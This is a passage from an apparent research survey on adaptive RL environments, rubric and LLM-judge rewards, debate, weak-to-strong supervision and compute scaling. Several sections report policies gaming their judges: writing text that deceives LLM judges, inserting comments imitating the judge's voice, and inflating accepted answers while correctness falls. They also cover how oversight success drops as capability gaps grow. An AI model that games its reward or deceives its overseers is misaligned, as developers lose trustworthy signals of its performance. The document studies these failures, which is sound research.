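The designer writes both the game and the hint, so it could also raise regret by leaving necessary information out of the game and putting it in the hint. Liu and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the agent plays every valid game as well as possible without hints. But their proof treats the hints as fixed, which rules out this strategy, and assumes the agent always plays as well as possible with a hint. In practice, measured regret was below zero for long stretches with the two smaller models, so their hints often made play worse.

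The win-rate band limits the exploit, because a game that the agent can't win without the hint earns at most 0.4. Over the run, the share of physics games that printed the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the games became harder, but the same drop would also occur if the designer moved information from the game into the hint.

### What SPADE achieved

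Liu and colleagues trained the same three Qwen3 models with SPADE as with RLVE, again for 400 steps. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 58.3 on the eight benchmarks, compared with 50.2 before training and 53.0 after RLVE. SPADE's lead over RLVE was under two points for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and RLVE did slightly better on the AIME contests at both sizes.

The largest model gained an average of 13 points on the four groups of Reasoning Gym puzzles, which accounts for about 6.6 points of its 8.1-point overall gain. It also gained 5.4 points in science and 4.1 in programming, which is better evidence of transfer because the training games look nothing like those tests. Its score in competition mathematics rose by only about a point, but training on RLVE's environments had lowered that score for a model of this size.

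In a second version, the designer writes simulated services, such as a bank or a help desk, and the agent carries out a user's instructions by calling tools. The largest model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, and from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL. Liu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on a fixed set of tool environments, so these results don't show how much the adaptive designer contributed.

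They tested the parts of the game version using the largest model. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, which inflates the scores of every version.

| Version | Average | Step of best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 | 303 |
| Another reward for the designer | 55.9 | not given |
| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 | 399 |
| No documents | 53.5 | 111 |
| No memory | 53.2 | 111 |
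| Fixed set of games by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 | 175 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 | 271 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 | |

Without documents or memory, the model peaked early and then declined. It also peaked before the halfway point when it trained on a fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. Adapting the games during training therefore seems to matter, although the GPT-5.5 run also lacked the memory.

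Comparing the version with neither designer training nor memory to the version that lacks only memory isolates the effect of training the designer, although Liu and colleagues say that the first version can't separate the two effects. The difference is 12.7 points, whereas removing only the documents or only the memory from full SPADE lowers the score by about 5. The 12.7 points may overstate the usual benefit of training the designer, because the version with neither scored only 40.5 at its best checkpoint, so the model must have fallen well below its starting point early and never recovered. Unsuitable games would more naturally slow learning than undo so much of it, and Liu and colleagues don't establish the cause of the drop.

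The alternative reward in the table scores a game by how far the agent's result differs from its recent average for that skill. It needs no hints, but a game the agent always wins can score as highly as one it always loses. Training with this reward still achieved about 70% of SPADE's gain. No version used the win-rate band without regret, or regret without the band, so we can't tell how much the hints add to a simpler rule that aims for a win rate near one half.

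A more direct measure of the designer's skill is the share of its games that are learnable, which Liu and colleagues define as games the agent wins between 20% and 80% of the time. This share was 16% in the first 40 steps, still 16% between steps 150 and 250, and 31% near the end. The designer improved slowly, and about two thirds of its games were still too easy or too hard at the end.

### How open-ended the loop is

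Liu and colleagues present SPADE as a step towards open-ended self-improvement, but its loop receives input from outside, most importantly the documents. They measured the variety of the games with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. Divided by the number of games, the score was 0.68 with documents and 0.04 without, equivalent to about 68 and 4 distinct games in every 100.

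Without documents, variety rose briefly around step 100 and then collapsed again. Between steps 290 and 312, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. The version with documents but without designer training or memory scored 0.70 for variety, so the variety came from the documents rather than from anything the designer learned. The supply of documents is finite, but the designer used only 1,513 of the 15,000 to write 3,310 games in the main run, and the web holds far more.

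People also chose the six skills, wrote the long instructions for the designer on what makes a good game, and chose the training algorithm. Cutting the skills from six to two lost more than half of the gain. Liu and colleagues note that the designer also can't write a game more complex than the underlying model can express. That limit should rise as models improve, unlike a fixed list of skills.

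An open-ended loop should also produce games that keep getting more demanding, but there is only modest evidence of this. The agent's win rate rose from 30% to 62% over the run, so the agent improved faster than the games became harder. The games stayed at about 320 lines of code, 13 hidden variables and 8 to 10 turns each. A simple classifier could barely tell games from the first half of the run from those in the second. In the tool-use version, programs became slightly shorter and had fewer tools. The clearest change was in the scoring, where the number of distinct reward levels per game rose from 3.7 to 5.8.

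The runs were also short. The main run lasted 400 steps, and its best checkpoint came at step 303. ProRL-1.5B-v2 trained on a fixed problem set for 3,000 steps before its gains nearly stopped. A loop that works for 400 steps may therefore still plateau later, as Pu and colleagues' self-play did.

The other question is who checks the verifier. The methods in this section get their correct answers from different places:

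| Method | What a model writes | Source of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| SCALER | Generator | Solutions to competition problems |
| Envs-FORGE | Whole task | Tests by the same model, which its own solution must pass |
| Absolute Zero | Program and input | Python interpreter |
| R-Zero | Question | The solver's most common answer |
| SPICE | Question and answer | A document |
| SPADE | Whole environment | Scoring code by the same model |

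SPADE gives the model the most freedom and has the weakest check. For games, the test before training checks only that the program runs. A language model later reviewed the games and judged at least 97% to be well-posed, but found that 7% to 10% had no final answer that a program could check objectively.

Tool-use environments go through two more checks. One rejects environments whose success tests cause an error at the start, and the other uses a language model to look for impossible tasks. Some faults still got through. In a help-desk environment from step 392, the first instruction is to find all new high-priority tickets, and the success test checks whether the database holds exactly two such tickets. Searching doesn't change the database, so the test gives the same result whether or not the agent has searched. The designer's instructions forbid such tests, but hundreds of steps of training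 had not eliminated them.

The designer's reward does little to discourage such faults. A verifier that accepts a random half of answers would give the agent a win rate of 50%, which earns the designer 0.6 out of 1, more than it gets for a sound game that the agent can't yet win without the hint. The game would count as learnable, and its rewards would vary between attempts, so GRPO would keep updating the policy on noise. Regret is the only part of the reward that could expose the fault, since a hint can't raise the win rate when the verifier accepts answers at random.

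A separate model could write a second verifier without seeing the first, and a game could enter training only if the two verifiers agreed on a sample of attempts. That would catch many errors of this kind but use more compute. It would work less well for errors that both models tend to make, and a designer trained on its reward might learn to favour games where both verifiers make the same mistake.

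## Tasks that no program can check

RLVE's environments need a program that can mark any answer and a setting that makes the next problem harder. Tasks such as writing a short story, a research report or medical advice have neither, even if a designer model can write endless new prompts for them. Zeng and colleagues left such tasks for future work because the tasks lack clear structure, which makes their difficulty hard to control. This is a large omission, since open-ended writing, advice and explanation make up an estimated 56% of chatbot use, according to a figure cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026).

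### Rubric rewards

The usual substitute for a marking program is a second language model, the judge, which applies a rubric, a list of written criteria. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets v to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then a weighted sum:

r = (sum of w × v over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

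Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache while on blood-pressure tablets. An invented rubric might mark two answers like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +3 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells the person to stop the tablets | −6 | 0 | 1 |

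Answer A earns 7/10, or 0.7. Answer B meets every positive criterion but also gives the dangerous advice, so it earns (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4. GRPO treats these rewards like any other partial credit.

Developers already use rubrics to train fairly large models. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 billion parameters to write small interactive web applications. An application earned nothing if its format or code was invalid, 0.1 if it would fail when run, and more than 0.2 if it worked, depending on which rubric items it violated and how badly. The judge also traced each failure to the lines of code that probably caused it, and training penalized those lines three times as heavily in below-average attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate on one benchmark from about 27% to 41%. However, the requests did not become harder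 as the model improved.

A fixed rubric can also stop being useful as training continues. When Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write stories scored against one, the training reward rose almost to its maximum because the model had learned what the judge would accept, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps. They became more repetitive than the untrained model's, and some contained stray symbols.

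### Judging is easier than writing

Motwani and colleagues start from the observation that a model can recognize a better story than it usually writes. They call the difference the generation-verification gap and define it as the average quality of the answer the model picks from N of its own, minus the average quality of a single answer.

To measure it, they had a model write N stories for a prompt, compare every pair and keep the story that won most often. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, then judged the chosen stories against ordinary ones. The chosen stories won more than half of the comparisons even when N was 2. The win rate rose with N and was higher for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. Quality was measured by GPT-5.2's judgments, so the experiment shows that the small models' judgments partly agree with GPT-5.2's.

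For N = 2, the gap is the average difference in quality between two answers to the same prompt, multiplied by the judge's advantage over chance in picking the better one. Suppose half of a model's stories are worth 0.8 and half 0.4. Two stories differ by 0.4 half the time, so the average difference is 0.2. If the judge picks the better story 75% of the time, its advantage over chance is 0.25, and the gap is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

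Motwani and colleagues prove that, for a small, idealized training step, the improvement in quality is proportional to this gap. The gap can disappear if the policy's stories become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. It turns negative if the judge starts to prefer the worse stories, and training then makes them worse.

The policy has nothing to learn from answers of equal quality, so the average difference in quality matters here just as having both correct and incorrect answers in a group does in a verifiable environment. The judge must also be skilled enough to tell which answers are better, a condition that a correct program always satisfies.

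### A rubric that grows during training

Rubric Curriculum RL uses the gap as a training signal, with no human ratings and no stronger model:

1. The policy writes eight stories for one of 200 prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the stories two at a time on a single criterion. Each story's score is the share of the other seven that it beats.
3. Training begins with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps the method adds another, such as plot, characters or tension, until it reaches the thirteenth, originality, at step 1,200.
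4. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

At step 350, for example, four criteria are active. Tension, the newest, has a weight of 1/2, and the three older criteria have 1/6 each. A story that beats five of the other seven on tension, and four, three and two of them on the older criteria, scores (1/2 × 5/7) + (1/6 × 9/7), or about 0.57.

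The interval of 100 steps comes from a test in which Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

Pairwise comparison also prevents the reward from reaching a ceiling. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average score in a group is always one half, however good the stories become. But the average reward therefore can't show whether the policy is improving. If the judge can no longer tell the stories apart, its arbitrary choices still produce winners and losers, so the effective prompt ratio would look normal while the policy trained on noise.

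This method keeps the same 200 prompts and introduces new judging criteria on a fixed schedule, however well the policy performs. The order of the criteria, planned to run from basic craft to subtler qualities, seems unimportant. On FictionBench, a story-writing test, the policy trained with the planned order won 74% of comparisons with the untrained model, and policies trained with three random orders won 74%, 80% and 81%. The benefit therefore probably comes from changing the criteria before the policy can exploit them, not from increasing difficulty.

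### What the growing rubric achieved

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair written by the trained model and the other by the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Its win rate on FictionBench kept rising past step 1,000 and reached about 75% by step 1,300, while the win rate from training with a fixed rubric levelled off at 55% to 65%.

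That comparison changes both the rubric and the kind of score. Motwani and colleagues also tested the two changes separately and repeated most of the experiment on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. There they used 13 medical criteria and added one every 50 steps. The last column covers the part of HealthBench whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed.

| Rubric | Scoring | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench gain | Gain on confirmed criteria |
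|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Each answer alone | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Growing | Each answer alone | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Fixed | In pairs | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Growing | In pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs in fiction and from the growing rubric in medicine. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, are easier to score on an absolute scale. Scores for tension or originality are less reliable, so comparisons help more in fiction.

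The size of the gain also depends on the judge and the scoring method. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's 59% of the time, but scored the trained model slightly lower on a rubric (40.0 against 40.8).

The run ended 100 steps after the last criterion was added, so we can't tell from it what happens when the list runs out. The rubric is then fixed again, and the policy could begin to exploit it. Motwani and colleagues suggest finding new criteria automatically. They also sketch a version for research tasks in which the policy first only gathers sources, then also combines them, and finally writes the report, with new criteria for each stage. That would come closer to a difficulty level for research, but they haven't tested it.

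### How good the judge has to be

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much the choice of judge matters. They screened 52 models as rubric markers, chose 12, and used each to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. They used three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as reference judges to score the trained policies, and measured how often each training judge agreed with them.

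These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on the hard part of HealthBench. Agreement is an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. General ability is the judge's score on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work.

| Training judge | Agreement | General ability | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 1115 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 549 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 1013 | 0.34 |
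| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 499 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 1045 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 725 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 239 | 0.21 |
| No training | | | 0.16 |

Agreement with the reference judges identified a very weak judge, LFM2, but did not reliably rank the others. GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more often than Grok 4.20 did, yet produced a worse policy. One likely reason is that GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers in a group. If a judge wrongly fails all eight answers on the same criterion, its agreement falls, but every answer loses the same amount of reward and the update doesn't change.

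General ability separates the judges somewhat better. On this test, all four judges that scored above 1,000 on GDPval produced policies that scored 0.32 or more, and none of the other eight did. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just 12 judges and no controlled repeats.

Averaged over all the tests, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored one point below those trained with the best available judge. Gemma costs about $0.45 per thousand tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, a reference judge. A still cheaper judge lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 on the full HealthBench mix, where it captured less than half of the possible gain. Plesner and colleagues never trained a policy with a reference judge, so they don't know how much better an expensive judge would have done.

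The 8-billion-parameter policy collapsed when its own starting model was the judge, ending at half its untrained score. Self-judging may not be the cause, because training with the same judge also made two smaller policies worse. The 4-billion-parameter policy fell from 0.15 to 0.09 and the smallest from 0.08 to 0.06. Motwani and colleagues' policies also improved with frozen copies of themselves as judges. The two studies differ in how the judge scored answers and how many criteria it marked at once, and Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause of the collapse.

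The study's more important limitation is that nearly all of these judges were more capable than the policies. Gemma 4 26B is cheap, but it scores about twice as high as Qwen3 8B on GDPval. The reference judges are stronger still, so they could probably distinguish a policy that had improved from one that had only learned to raise its judge's scores. A developer training the strongest model has no stronger model to use as either kind of judge.

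Even a stronger judge can mistake deceptive text for good text. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a large model labelled examples to train smaller judges, which were then used to train policies. Policies easily exploited the judges that did not reason before deciding. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well even when the large model judged them, but this was partly because they had learned to write text that deceives language-model judges in general, which scores from other models would not expose.

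### A judge weaker than the policy

Rubric Curriculum RL includes a mild case of a judge weaker than the policy it judges. By the end of training, the frozen judge was comparing stories by a model whose stories beat the judge's own about three quarters of the time. To study this problem directly, researchers use tasks with known answers, hide the answers from training, and then check the judge's verdicts against those answers.

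Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics, with a language model as the only source of reward. These are the results for the smaller policy, with half a billion parameters, after 150 steps:

| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
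| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Known correct answers | | 33% → 32% |

The rewards rose rapidly without any actual progress. The last row shows that this small policy would not have improved in so short a run even with a perfect verifier. The larger policy gained about five points when its rewards came from correct answers, but made no detectable gain when they came from any of the judges.

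Wang asked whether reward hacking depends on the policy's lead over the judge or on the judge's own quality. If the lead matters, developers must improve their judges as fast as their policies, but if quality matters, a good enough judge might keep working as policies improve. Over 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less thoroughly, and the lead showed no clear effect. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations formally, and only one had a policy larger than its judge.

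In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set up a policy that overtakes its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The policy's accuracy rose, then fell as it learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge's voice. After 60% of training, it did this in nearly every answer.

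### Adding a critic

Debate is one proposed remedy. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the same policy acts as a solver, which writes an answer, and a critic, which argues that the answer is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

With debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the policy kept its best performance. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Holding the peak matters more than raising it, because without known answers a developer can't tell when to stop training.

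Debate worked only with restrictions. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. A limit of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy. The judge was also not very far behind the policy, since it could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

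Kenton and colleagues also tried pairwise comparison, and the policy learned to exploit it faster than it learned to exploit ordinary scoring. Motwani and colleagues found the opposite for fiction. The results may differ because a mathematical answer is right or wrong on its own, so comparing two answers lets differences in style influence the verdict, whereas style is part of what makes a story good.

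Debate can still help when the difference in ability is larger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, which solved 12.5%. Adding a critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 points, compared with hearing only the solver defend its answer. Debate helped in three of the paper's five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gains came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, the errors that do the most damage in training. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings can only suggest that this pattern holds generally, and the study did not train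 any policies.

People may eventually have to judge models stronger than any trusted AI judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though random guessing would score 50%. Hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the false statement did not improve it. Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance.

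### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak supervisor can also provide examples for the stronger model to learn from. Researchers measure the result by the performance gap recovered. For example, if the supervisor scores 50%, and the stronger model scores 65% when trained on the supervisor's answers and 80% when trained on correct ones, the performance gap recovered is 15 of 30 points, or 0.5.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes experiments with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two human researchers spent a week improving existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Their best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. When Anthropic applied it to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, the method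 brought no statistically significant improvement.

The Claude agents could also send each idea to a server that scored it using the known right answers, and they used these scores to choose among many methods. A developer whose model has surpassed every judge would have no such server and would have to rely on methods chosen on easier tasks. The drop from 0.97 to no clear gain shows how unreliable such methods can be.

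In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticizes the strong model's answers, which is less demanding than writing or marking answers. Training on the more useful critiques improved the strong model's scores on reasoning and alignment benchmarks.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. It treated oversight as a game between the two and rated both on the Elo scale from chess, where a difference of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten times as often as it loses. At that difference, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game.

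These rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Engels found that the success rates fall further as the supervised systems become stronger. A developer could use the same approach to keep training on open-ended tasks. A frozen judge falls further behind as the policy improves, so the developer would have to replace it periodically, and the obvious replacement is the newly trained policy. If that policy had learned to exploit the old judge, the new judge would have the same faults.

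## What it costs to keep raising the difficulty

Even with a perfect verifier, training on harder problems takes more compute. The policy writes longer attempts and fails more often, and the two effects multiply.

### The price of one success

A policy that solves a problem with probability p needs 1/p attempts, on average, to solve it once. If each attempt takes L tokens, one success costs L/p tokens. A problem that is twice as long and solved half as often therefore costs four times as much per success. Here are some invented cases:

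| Problem | Tokens per attempt | Solve rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Twice as long, solved half as often | 2,000 | 25% | 8,000 |
| Ten times as long, solved a tenth as often | 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
| Ten times as long, solved as often | 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 |

An adaptive environment is meant to produce the conditions in the last row. It keeps p in a useful range by raising the difficulty only when the policy is ready, but it doesn't limit the answer length L. Longer answers are largely why frontier learning ran more slowly than prioritized level replay on DICE.

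In RLVE's sorting environment, each level makes the list 10% longer. If attempts lengthen in proportion and the policy needs the same number of them to pass each level, total compute also grows by about 10% per level. Ten times the compute is then enough for about 24 more levels, as long as the answers still fit within the model's output limit. In a satisfiability problem, each extra variable doubles the work for a policy that tries every assignment. If each level added one variable, ten times the compute would be enough for about three more levels. Progress would slow even if the learning signal never weakened.

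The policy can avoid some of this cost by learning to solve problems in fewer steps, and a developer can reward it for doing so. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a penalty on thinking time. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further.

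Long attempts also slow down training. More GPUs allow more attempts at once, but each attempt still has to run from beginning to end, and ordinary GRPO waits for the slowest one in the group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reduced the waiting by having some GPUs generate attempts continuously while others updated the policy. The generating GPUs switched to the new parameters mid-answer, and the others paused if they got eight steps ahead. This reached about the same final performance as the older method with less compute. But most of these runs capped attempts at about 14,000 tokens, so they don't show how well the method would work for agents that spend hours on a task.

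Measuring a problem's difficulty can also take compute. RLVE and frontier learning reuse the training rollouts, so the measurement takes no extra compute. Sancaktar and colleagues instead generated easier and harder variants of their problems before training. A model wrote a problem, and a weaker setting of the same model attempted it 32 times. The original setting then made the problem harder if more than 65% of the attempts had succeeded, or easier if none had. With six rounds per starting example, this takes up to 192 attempts before training begins. Eight attempts per round would have used less compute, but the estimates were too noisy. The measured difficulty may also be wrong for the policy, whose strengths may differ from those of the model that attempted the problems.

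### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a formula that predicts what further training will bring. They settled on an S-shaped curve for R, the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, after C hours of compute:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one set of fits, B was about 2 for the best recipe tested. At that value, a run that makes half of its possible gain in 10,000 GPU-hours makes 90% of it by 30,000 and 99% by 100,000.

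The formula predicted long runs well. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second. The ceiling varied with the training recipe. Calculating the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, which suggests that longer answers are sometimes worth the slower start.

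Khatri and colleagues state that the formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. Their mathematics runs reused the same 53,000 problems, apart from 1,000 held out for testing. One change that raised the ceiling was permanently dropping any problem once the policy solved it at least 90% of the time. RLVE uses the same threshold, but it adds a harder level when the policy reaches it instead of shrinking the set. The ceiling A therefore describes a run that is using up its problems, and an adaptive environment might have a higher ceiling or none within reach.

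In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find how best to divide a compute budget between rollouts per problem, problems per step and number of steps. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget, then levelled off. On their easier problems, 512 rollouts remained the best choice at high budgets, even compared with 2,048. They argue that this is "expected" when the model and the problems are fixed, because the model eventually stops learning from more attempts at the same problems. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the limit fell to 256 rollouts, and using 512 made the policy worse on new problems.

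Fewer rollouts worked better on the harder problems. More attempts find more rare successes, but many of those attempts went to problems the policy never solved. With a limited budget, the policy learned more from frequent updates on hard problems it could sometimes solve. This supports raising the difficulty in small steps as the policy improves, rather than using many rollouts to find successes on problems far beyond its ability.

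In *BroRL*, Liu and colleagues got more out of sampling 512 attempts per problem than 16, partly because it used their GPUs more efficiently. The GPUs produced 72.4 attempts per second with 512 per problem and 36.5 with 16, because small batches left them waiting for data from memory. Multiplying by the share of attempts that survived filtering gives about 45 useful attempts per second against 15, but this overstates the advantage because a group with one success counts as 512 useful attempts. With equal compute of about 140 hours, the 512-attempt version scored only a third of a percentage point higher across more than 10,000 test problems. That difference is too large to be luck in the test, but each version was trained only once.

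An alternative to the S-shaped curve is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points and performance never levels off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both shapes to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Up to step 200, they could barely tell the curves apart. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added programming problems bent towards a ceiling. Predictions were also much less reliable for programming and planning benchmarks than for mathematics. A developer can't tell from steady early gains whether a plateau is coming.

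The training data differed across these measurements:

| Source | Training problems | Effect of more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 53,000, fixed | Gains approach a ceiling |
| *IsoCompute Playbook* | 500 to 6,000, fixed | Extra rollouts eventually stop helping |
| Liu and colleagues, *BroRL* | Five kinds of task, fixed | Stalled with 16 rollouts, rose with 512 |
| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | 48,000 or 53,000, fixed | One run kept rising, the other flattened |
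| Meta, on Muse Spark | Not disclosed | Straight line against the logarithm of training steps |

None of the runs with known data replaced mastered problems with harder ones, so their plateaus may not apply to adaptive environments. The evidence from adaptive environments covers far less compute. RLVE's main test used about 1,100 GPU-hours, roughly a hundredth of Khatri and colleagues' longest run. Because an adaptive environment keeps the solve rate on its own problems roughly constant, a long run would also need a different measure of progress, such as the difficulty level reached or scores on outside tasks.

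### Ord's case that returns are poor

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive to scale much further. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compares two ways to use more compute, during training and when the finished model answers questions:

1. OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, show AIME scores rising with both. Using about 100 times more compute to answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.
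2. The second slope is half as steep, so an equal gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Moving from 20% to 80% by training would take 10,000 times the compute. A chart for OpenAI's next model, o3, roughly agrees, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
3. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Earlier estimates equate that with 1,000 times more compute for answering.
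4. Doubling the number of tenfold increases again, a similar jump from reinforcement learning would take about 1,000,000 times more.

These gains have been affordable so far because developers initially spent very little on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to a model's training bill, using ten times as much adds 10%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, using ten times as much multiplies the whole bill by 5.5. Ord thinks xAI's Grok 4 reached that point in 2025 and that the other leading developers were close. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended.

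The returns are poor partly because each reward gives the policy little information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, however long the attempt, and it carries a full bit only when the solve rate is one half. At a solve rate of one in a hundred, it carries about 0.08 bits. Adaptive difficulty can keep the information per attempt near its maximum, but the information per token still falls as attempts get longer.

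The million-fold figure is the weakest part of the argument because it multiplies several rough conversion rates and takes its training slope from one developer's scores on one mathematics competition. OpenAI also didn't say what problems it trained on, so the charts can't show whether fresh or harder problems would have made the slope steeper. Better methods can also change the returns, as the precision fix did for Khatri and colleagues.

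The slope may also depend on the model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models on chess, where they could control both pre-training and reinforcement learning. The gain from additional reinforcement learning rose roughly in proportion to the amount of pre-training text. If language models behave the same way, a better base model would gain more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, although chess is a much narrower task.

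Developers have also kept finding gains. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, so 18 months of progress came from reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. Ord's account allows for this, because scaling up reinforcement learning still took relatively little compute in those years. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, made a more telling claim in November 2026, that the improvements from Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 and from GPT-5.5 to 5.6 also came without new pre-training. If so, these gains had not run out a year after Ord's essay. But the developers haven't published how much compute the gains took, so outsiders can't check his exchange rate against them.

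Ord's objection still applies to an adaptive environment, because he already assumes that the curve doesn't plateau. He treats it as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and levels accumulate the same way in the sorting example. Harder problems can keep that line from flattening, but each equal gain will still take several times as much compute as the one before.

### Paying for realistic environments

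Sorting problems cost almost nothing to produce, but realistic tasks with software are expensive. For a piece in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain collected answers from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build environments. They and earlier reports gave these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
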